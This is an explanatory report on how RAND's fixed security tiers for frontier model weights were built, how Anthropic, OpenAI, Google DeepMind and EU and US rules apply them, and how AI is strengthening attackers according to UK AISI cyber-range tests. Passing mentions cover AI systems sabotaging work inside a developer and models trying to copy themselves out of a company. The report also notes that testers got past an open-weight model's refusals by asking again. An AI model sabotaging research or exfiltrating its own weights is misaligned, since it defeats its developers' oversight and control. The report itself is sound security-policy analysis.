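# Updating fixed security tiers for AI developers as AI strengthens attackers

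## What are fixed security tiers, and how were they built?

A security tier is a level of protection defined by the attackers it should stop, from amateurs at the lowest tier to the most determined operations of leading states at the highest. Companies that develop frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, use such tiers to decide how heavily to guard their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The tiers are fixed in that their written descriptions of the attackers, what those attackers can do, and which measures stop them stay the same until someone revises them.

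*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) supplies much of the vocabulary for fixed security tiers. It defines five classes of attacker and five matching levels of security. RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, published the report after the team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

### Why developers guard weights, and against whom

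Developers use large amounts of computing power, data and research to produce a frontier model's weights. Nevo and colleagues cite estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and needs only the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) and computing power to run it. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and the computing power cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words) in 2024.

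A developer can't undo the theft of its model's weights. A company can change leaked passwords, but stolen weights keep working on the thief's own machines, where the developer can't monitor their use or ban accounts. The thief can also pass on copies. By 2024 such a theft had happened to a leading model of its day at least once, and arguably twice. Nevo and colleagues point to press reports on a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

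Weights are also easier to protect than a developer's other secrets. An engineer can memorize an architecture, but frontier weights fill terabytes of storage, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file.

How much security an AI developer needs depends on who might attack it. Strong security is expensive and slows research, and the cost rises steeply with each level, so developers need a way to decide what to do first. By the end of 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had published voluntary policies that tied safety requirements to what a model can do. Policies of this type often express security as a list of attackers the developer should be able to keep out, but they did not yet specify which measures would keep those attackers out. General security frameworks did not specify them either. The trend had been toward letting organisations define their own requirements,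 as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework does. Nevo and colleagues find that reasonable where a company mostly bears its own losses, but where a theft could harm the public, they want developers and policymakers to mean the same thing by "secure against criminals".

### Five classes of attacker

The scheme sorts attacks by operational capacity (OC), the resources and capabilities behind a single operation. RAND defines each class as operations roughly as capable as those of a specified team, or less capable.

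| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No attack infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access (insiders: the reverse) |
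| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

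The classes describe operations, so one group can appear in several of them. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks opportunistically and as OC3 when it commits months to one target. The leading states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few that matter most to them. The headcounts indicate capability, so an operation belongs in OC3 if it is about as capable as ten professionals with $1 million, however many people it employs.

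The attacker's budget grows unevenly between classes, tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. Nevo and colleagues stress that the classes are thresholds on a continuum rather than five distinct kinds of attacker. They simplified funding, expertise, workforce, access and infrastructure into one scale, on which each class can by definition do everything the lower classes can.

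Unusually, OC3 groups organised criminals with insiders, people such as a disgruntled employee or a senior researcher who misuse their legitimate access. An insider has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal syndicate but already has access. The two are grouped because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. The measures overlap only in part, so the protections for this class combine both sets.

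### Thirty-eight ways in, each with a score

The next step was a list of attack vectors, distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. A vector made the list if the team found a successful real-world case, if most experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The result was 38 vectors in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code (4 vectors)
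- compromising existing credentials (4)
- undermining the access control system (4)
- bypassing the main security system altogether, for instance through a forgotten copy of the weights (3)
- attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers (5)
- unusual routes to data or networks, such as wiretaps (3)
- physical access (7)
- the supply chain (3)
- human intelligence, such as bribery (5)

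Each vector then received a feasibility score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. Each score covers a 20-point range in the chance of success, from 1 for up to 20 percent to 5 for more than 80 percent. Experts proposed scores, commented on the draft table and then debated it in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors. Nevo and colleagues describe the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, since some of the feedback was qualitative and could not be averaged.

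Each percentage estimates the chance that one operation by the most capable actor in its class would succeed against an average technology company. The company is assumed to have only commonplace security, plus any particular defence that the attack vector is meant to defeat. An operation succeeds if it contributes directly to stealing the weights, even if the thief needs further steps to finish. The estimate also accounts for whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and the risk.

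A vector with a score of 1 can therefore still succeed. If a vector has a 10 percent chance of success and ten operations try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Nevo and colleagues note that many attempts raise the overall odds, but the scores don't account for the number of attempts.

### From scores to levels

Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is the protection a system needs to thwart the attacker class, or operational capacity, of the same number. A measure against a given attack vector first appears in the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 on that vector.

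"Organizational leverage attacks", in which an adversary gains a hold over the developer as an institution, show how the rule works. The adversary might make an innocent-looking investment, then use its position to push for a partnership that gives another organisation legitimate access to sensitive systems. This vector scores 1 for amateurs, lone professionals and criminal syndicates, who each have at most a one-in-five chance of success. It scores 3 for a standard state operation (OC4), which has roughly even odds, and 5 for a top-priority one, which will probably succeed. OC4 is the lowest class that scores above 1, so the defence belongs in SL4. The SL4 measure is "vetting of investors and other positions of influence", with US government guidelines on foreign ownership as a suggested aid. SL5 includes it too, because each level includes all the controls below it.

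Other vectors land elsewhere:

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Level under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Organizational leverage attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
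| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

(A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor and the defenders do not yet know about.)

The rule assigns ten of the 38 vectors to SL1, five to SL2, fourteen to SL3, eight to SL4 and one to SL5. Nine vectors therefore need a defence only at SL4 or above, although the text of the RAND report gives the number as eight.

SL3 has the largest share, with fourteen vectors. On ten of them, OC3 (a syndicate with $1 million) scores exactly 2 and OC2 (a lone professional with $10,000) scores 1. That is a difference of one point on a five-point scale, which is smaller than the definitions of the classes suggest. If something raised OC2's score on one of those vectors from 1 to 2, the rule would move the matching defence down from SL3 to SL2, although neither the defence nor the syndicate had changed.

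Nevo and colleagues used the rule as a starting point for the lists of measures, then adjusted the lists in repeated rounds with experts. The final lists differ from the rule on zero-days, for example. An OC2 attacker scores 2 on finding and exploiting a zero-day, and SL2 includes some relevant measures, such as rewards for outsiders who report flaws. But the requirement aimed directly at occasional zero-days appears only in SL3. This requirement is for two independent layers of security, each of which holds even if the other fails completely.

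### The goal and the list

Each security level has a security goal and a set of benchmark controls, and later arguments about updating the tiers depend on keeping the two apart. The security goal is the promised outcome. For SL3, it is a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats. The wording is weaker at the top level, SL5, where the goal is a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. The benchmark controls are the minimum concrete measures that the experts thought would meet the goal.

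The controls get much stricter at higher levels. Production systems must install security updates within 21 days at SL2, and critical ones within seven days at SL3. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. SL4 calls for a security team of about 100 people. SL5 requires weights to be kept on completely isolated networks or inside tamper-proof hardware that nobody had yet built for AI. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues judged SL5 out of reach and warned that some of the measures needed against the strongest states might take around five years to develop and deploy.

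A security tier's goal can stay the same while the controls under it stop working. For example, SL3 aims to stop insiders from stealing the weights, but researchers sometimes need to run their own code on them. One option in the benchmark allows this on a server that limits how much data can leave. In its example, up to 50 accounts may each take out 1 gigabyte a month, so all 50 acting together would need 20 months to remove a 1-terabyte model. But compressed copies work decently, so Nevo and colleagues advise developers to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller, which cuts the time to two months or less. An uncompressed 50-gigabyte model would take one month. They acknowledge that if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities, this kind of limit "may cease to be tenable".

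For this reason they call the lists a means of calibration, not a standard, and expect them to need correction. Later RAND work has kept the attacker classes but changed the assets and defenses it considers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five operational capacities to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, with 44 attack vectors and a new set of levels. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes building a facility specifically to meet the SL5 goal.

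### How firm the scores are

The scores are estimates of what attackers could do in 2024. Nevo and colleagues write that some might change substantially. They marked with an asterisk seven vectors whose nature could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and the five attacks specific to AI. They did not mark finding and exploiting zero-days. They expected AI tools to help attackers and suspected that spearphishing, which tailors fraudulent messages to one victim, would be among the first techniques to benefit.

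They also thought they were more likely to have understated the threat than overstated it. Experts may not know every attack vector, new tools make old attacks easier to carry out, and many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the great majority of well-resourced state attacks never become public.

The experts agreed less about the higher security levels. They had little dispute about the controls for SL1 and SL2, and on SL3 some wanted a little more and some a little less. Their views on SL4 and SL5 were hard to reconcile. The most extreme were that the SL3 controls would already stop every attacker and that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The experts argued most about the measures that would reduce productivity the most. They also agreed much more on feasibility for OC1 to OC3 than for the two state-level classes, so the best-supported scores in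 the table are those for amateurs, lone professionals, criminals and insiders. Even those scores are supported only for what such attackers could do at the time.

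## What do current policies and rules require, and against which attackers?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that ties the protection of model weights to what a model can do. The European Union, California and New York have since adopted rules that call for large developers to document how they secure their models. These policies and rules differ in which attackers they cover, and several let the developer choose which attackers to plan for. None of the versions described here contains a rule that raises the required protection when attackers get stronger.

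### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and describes it as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain capability level, the company would introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. It called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recounts that the company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

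ASL-3 is the most important level for protecting model weights today. It covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective May 14, 2025, describes most fully which attackers ASL-3 should stop. Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" and sorted the attackers into two lists.

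In scope:

- hacktivists, criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- employees, with a large exception described below
- state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques

Out of scope:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with novel attack chains (new combinations of steps for breaking in) or by compromising an insider
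- about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources or backing and can develop novel attack chains using zero-days

Anthropic justified the exclusions by arguing that these attackers would gain little from the theft, not that they would be hard to keep out. It expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The exclusions therefore depend on how dangerous the model is, and a more capable model would bring the same attackers back into scope.

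Anthropic's estimate of about ten excluded groups depends on how few groups can build zero-day attack chains. The exclusion also requires state-level resources or backing, so a criminal group with neither stays in scope even if it learns to build such chains. Anthropic would then have to protect against a kind of attack that it had associated with a handful of excluded groups. The estimate is compatible with RAND's high score for criminal syndicates on zero-days, because it concerns how many groups have the skill and resources, not how well the best of them would do.

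To show that it meets ASL-3, the company has to satisfy four criteria:

- **Threat modelling.** Anthropic must map attackers, assets and attack vectors, and specify how it will revise that map over time.
- **Security frameworks.** It must follow established standards for access control, software supply chains and monitoring. It expects this to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks.
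- **Audits.** It must plan independent checks, including periodic tests by expert red teams, who attack a system with its owner's permission.
- **Third-party environments.** It must document how models that run on a partner's systems meet the same criteria.

Version 2.2 points to RAND's report as guidance to align with "where appropriate". It does not adopt RAND's list of controls.

### The narrowing on insiders

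ASL-3 differs most clearly from RAND's SL3 in its exception for employees. SL3 aims to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates, but ASL-3 covers only insiders Anthropic calls "basic", who have neither standing nor temporary access to systems that process model weights. "Sophisticated" insiders have standing access or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic bases these labels on access rather than skill, so an engineer with no hacking experience counts as sophisticated if she can request access.

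In May 2025, Anthropic's version 2.2 widened the exception to cover all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It had previously covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly capable employees who act under a foreign government's control. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) describes this as a minor revision to a footnote.

Anthropic gave two reasons, one for each danger that triggers ASL-3. In the weapons scenario, large numbers of people get hold of a model without its safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that defeats the safeguards across many requests, than through theft. It added that only a relatively small number of employees might be able to steal the weights. In the scenario where AI automates research, the danger comes mostly from AI systems sabotaging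 work inside the company, which doesn't require theft.

One weakness in the weapons argument is that an insider who steals the weights can also publish them. Like a universal jailbreak, this would give large numbers of people an unguarded model, but a developer can patch a jailbreak. Few employees are capable of doing this, which makes it less likely but would not reduce the harm if it happened.

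About a week after the change, Anthropic announced that it had activated its ASL-3 protections, and critics objected that it had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. They also said outsiders could not tell how many employees could get the relevant access. Anthropic listed more than 100 security controls, including requiring two people to authorise any access to the weights and allowing only approved software on company computers. It aimed these protections primarily at sophisticated non-state attackers.

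### From required controls to arguments

Version 2.2 also described a future ASL-4 security standard that would protect against theft by state-level adversaries, but Anthropic left most of the detail to a later update. Anthropic then rewrote the policy as version 3.0, effective February 24, 2026, and stopped defining future levels by lists of controls. A specific list had proved "overly rigid", according to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026). The company now prefers to state what argument a developer should be able to make about risk and which attackers it should address.

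The rewrite also dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on all frontier developers together, and that if one paused to strengthen its safeguards while others carried on with weak ones, the least careful companies would set the pace. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

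The two columns differ sharply on weight security:

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI significantly helps people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | A strong argument that theft won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, with precautions against opportunistic theft |
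| AI replaces the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
| AI fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large research teams | Ambitious security research projects, and comprehensive monitoring of internal AI development | Roughly SL4, plus protection from insiders up to the chief executive |

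Unlike RAND's level, Anthropic's SL4 recommendation can change. Anthropic would set security against the strongest plausible attackers who do not take part in a credible safety regime. Companies or states inside such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. The required level could therefore fall after an international agreement, or rise if a capable state stayed outside. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons has a similar proviso, which ties the level to the "strongest and most plausible" attackers. In principle, the standard can track attackers' strength, but Anthropic has set no date or measurement for reassessing that strength.

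The insider recommendation is much stricter than ASL-3. At the threshold for automated research, even malicious employees with maximal access should gain no significant help toward causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require internal rules, compartmentalised access and monitoring that apply to the most privileged engineers and the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to use AI to analyse internal records for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders, but does not guarantee that it will meet the recommended standard.

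Anthropic still commits to delaying its work in two situations, both of which involve a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
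- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own protections at least match theirs.

If a single competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but does not commit to delaying. Version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, clarified that the company may also pause in other circumstances. A theft attempt by a newly capable criminal group does not by itself trigger any of these commitments.

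The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the mention of SL4 and of insiders up to the chief executive, but called the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also pointed out that if the industry column describes what it takes to keep the world safe, a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough.

### How Anthropic revises its plans

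Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must publish each new version, with a changelog, by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026. The four after version 3.0 dealt with capability thresholds, reporting and oversight, and their changelogs list no change to the attackers or the security levels.

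Anthropic describes its security work mainly in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets dated goals that the company calls public targets, not hard commitments. The goals of October 19, 2026 include one on general security, under which Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 1, 2027. These would harden its internal systems against attempts to compromise its weights and training. The company keeps some details of its protections private to avoid helping attackers.

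That date may be too late. Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry once AI can automate the work of top research teams, and it thinks its own models could plausibly do so as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but the roadmap does not commit the company to SL4 by any date.

The roadmap also records a delay to Anthropic's long-range security research. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the first deadline from May 15 to September 30 because it wanted the staff for general hardening work. It also said it had become sceptical that isolated networks, a feature of RAND's SL5, were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices and begun putting an inventory of the needed controls into production. It had spent most of the effort measuring how much these practices reduced productivity,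 and had set aside the matching physical security measures in favour of other work. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

Anthropic has also gone beyond its written triggers. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November to January. One purpose was to improve the safeguards around its weights, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and reported that it had fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if progress by January did not satisfy the company, as reported in The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed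 limit' on AI*. Anthropic presented the delay as voluntary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes writing risk assessments, independent testing and embedded outside evaluators into law.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* classes a model's dangerous capabilities as High if they could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if they could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI required High models to have security controls that meet its own High standard, which covers threat modelling, layered defences, access management, supply chains and audits. For Critical models, it promised to halt further development until it had specified the safeguards and security controls needed to meet a Critical standard.

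OpenAI did not tie either standard to one of RAND's levels, so a reader can't easily tell whether High is meant to stop a criminal syndicate or a state intelligence service. The framework allows OpenAI to loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, say so publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. The framework has no similar clause for tightening requirements when attackers become more capable.

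Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's scale directly. The September 2025 version recommends protection generally in line with SL2 for models that could give significant help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. The company aligns with RAND's security goals but does not use its benchmark controls.

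Setting a goal instead of a fixed list of controls means that DeepMind has to do more as attackers improve. But outsiders can check a list far more easily than a goal, and DeepMind largely judges for itself whether its controls meet the goal. It planned to review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it had reason to think the framework had become inadequate.

### The European Code and the state laws

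GovAI credits company policies of this kind as a foundation for the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. On weight security, the three sets of rules mostly require developers to state and justify their own choices.

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers their protections should stop, including non-state outsiders, insiders and any other attackers they expect. The goal must take account of the current and expected capabilities of their models. To meet it, signatories adopt the measures listed in an appendix or others that achieve the same objectives. The listed measures also cover models that try to copy themselves out of the company.

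The Code sets no minimum level on RAND's scale. It requires protection from insiders without stating how much access or skill they might have, which leaves room for a division like Anthropic's. The security commitment can also stop applying to a model over time, because a model is exempt if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Stealing such a model would gain a thief little. Signatories must reassess their framework at least every 12 months, and earlier if they have reason to believe that something has materially undermined its adequacy. A sharp rise in attackers' skill could count as such a reason, though the developer decides whether it does.

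California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework on catastrophic risk. The developer must describe its cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". This wording covers all attackers but doesn't specify how strong the protection must be against any of them. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and a justification. Anthropic's scaling policy is voluntary, and the company addresses the definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks.

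New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required protections that appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access, "including by sophisticated actors". That wording came closer than California's to describing a strong attacker, though it did not specify the attacker's budget or skill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it much closer to California's law.

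### Where attackers strengthened by AI appear

Several of the texts address AI as a hacking tool, but mainly as a danger that the developer's own model might pose to others. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed AI that finds novel zero-day exploit chains or automates network intrusions as a capability under "ongoing assessment", with no threshold and no required safeguards. The four capability thresholds in version 3.4 do not include cyberattacks, and the policy has no clause on thieves who use AI to steal weights. The roadmap comes closer to addressing that threat. In it, Anthropic reports that it has already seen sophisticated attempts to misuse its systems for espionage, and warns that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". It attributes this uncertainty to attackers' adaptability and the changing risk landscape, without singling out AI.

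OpenAI and DeepMind have thresholds for cyber capabilities, and both tie them to the security of the model that reaches them. OpenAI's High threshold, for example, includes automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws. The stronger protection keeps thieves from getting that model, but it does not address what criminals can do against the company's other weights once they have paid for access to a comparable tool or downloaded one. The EU Code has a similar gap. Signatories assess the risk that their models enable large cyberattacks, and they set their security goal in a separate step. They could use the assessment to inform the goal, since the goal must reflect what their models can do, but the Code does not require them to count their own models among the attackers' tools.

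| Document | Named attacker | Excluded attacker | Required level | Update clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, basic insiders, untargeted state programmes | Targeted state programmes, about ten state-level non-state groups, insiders who can reach the weights | ASL-3 | Company must plan how to revise its threat model |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026), own plan | No new list | No new list | ASL-3 or better | Board approves changes; company publishes each version and a changelog |
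| Anthropic, version 3.4, industry recommendation | Strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime; insiders up to the chief executive | Members of such a regime | Roughly SL4 at the two highest thresholds | Company expects significant change as it learns more |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | No RAND class | None listed | Own High standard; halt at Critical until a standard exists | May adjust if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
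| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Those of the matching RAND goal | Those above the matching goal | SL2 to SL4 by capability | At least yearly review |
| EU Code (July 2025) | Non-state outsiders, insiders, others the developer expects | Developer decides | Developer's own Security Goal | At least every 12 months, or sooner if something undermines adequacy |
| California SB 53 | "Internal or external parties" | None | None; developer describes its practices | Yearly review; publish material changes within 30 days |
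| New York RAISE Act (as passed June 2025) | Includes "sophisticated actors" | None | Protections that "appropriately reduce" risk | Yearly review |

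## How much has AI raised what poorly resourced attackers can do?

RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024. AI can give attackers uplift, meaning they achieve more than they could without AI. If most of the uplift goes to amateurs and criminals, the gap between them and better-resourced attackers narrows, an effect known as tier compression. But a tier can fail even without compression. If AI strengthens every attacker equally, criminals remain weaker than states but become stronger than the criminals SL3 was designed to stop.

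### Longer tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers one of its main measures, the time horizon. AISI gives models self-contained exercises, such as reverse engineering a program or breaking into a web application, and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

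In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. This raised the implied annual growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or part of a new, faster trend.

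The direction of the trend is well supported. The February estimate of the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Figures from METR, a research nonprofit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering tasks.

The latest time horizons are much less certain. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the exercises can no longer measure the limit of its ability. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable over time but understates what an attacker using more tokens could get from the same model.

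These tasks are also much smaller than the operations in RAND's scheme. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, while a criminal syndicate (OC3) has ten professionals working for several months. AI can now do pieces of such an operation on targets that nobody is defending, but the time horizons don't show whether it can carry out a whole one.

### Whole networks

AISI tests longer operations on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts.

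The Last Ones is an easy target in several ways. The attacker starts inside the network, the designers planted a route to the goal, and there are no defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder range with no planted route. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that automatically looks for malicious activity. AISI spent five months on it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

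AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This weakens the argument that AI only speeds up what an attacker already knows how to do.

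Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. RAND allows an amateur operation (OC1) up to $1,000, enough for five GPT-6.2 Astra runs at the median cost.

An amateur can't simply buy those runs, however. AISI had switched off the safeguards that block cyberattacks in the public versions of the models. Help Net Security lists several other ways in which the test was easier than a real attack:

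- No security team, human or AI, was watching the network and responding.
- A configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside, although they still had no login details.
- AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.
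- The network was small and had no cloud services.

AISI also tested only what the models can do alone, not how much they would help a human attacker, and a person steering a model could do better. A real attacker would still have to get around the safeguards, gain initial access and avoid or outpace any defenders, as AISI noted in a passage quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

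The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on defence, took a similar view. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, and were not evidence that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Engadget reports that the NCSC advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. That would include RAND's feasibility scores.

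### How soon anyone can download the same skill

Safeguards and account bans only work while a developer controls access to its model. The weights of an open-weight model are published, so anyone can run it without monitoring and remove its safeguards. What amateurs and criminals can do therefore depends more on how quickly open-weight models catch up with the leading models than on the best score on any test.

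In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the leading open-weight model it tested, came out in June 2026 and did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. It did so at every level of difficulty, from tasks for a technical person with little security knowledge to tasks for someone with more than ten years' experience. On The Last Ones, a cyber range, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

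The open-weight models were also cheaper to run:

| What was bought | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One full-length attempt at The Last Ones | About $85 (Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6) | About $46 (GLM-5.2) or $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One short task, Opus 4.6 against GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| One short task, Opus 4.5 against DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 |

The short-task prices compare equal work because they cover only tasks that both models solved every time. The range prices don't compare equal work, because DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress on The Last Ones than the closed models did. They are also advertised prices, and AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ. Safeguards did little to hinder the testing, as AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

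Kimi K3, a stronger model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in the same month, with its weights due to follow. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models averaged 28.5. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to more than 40 percent.

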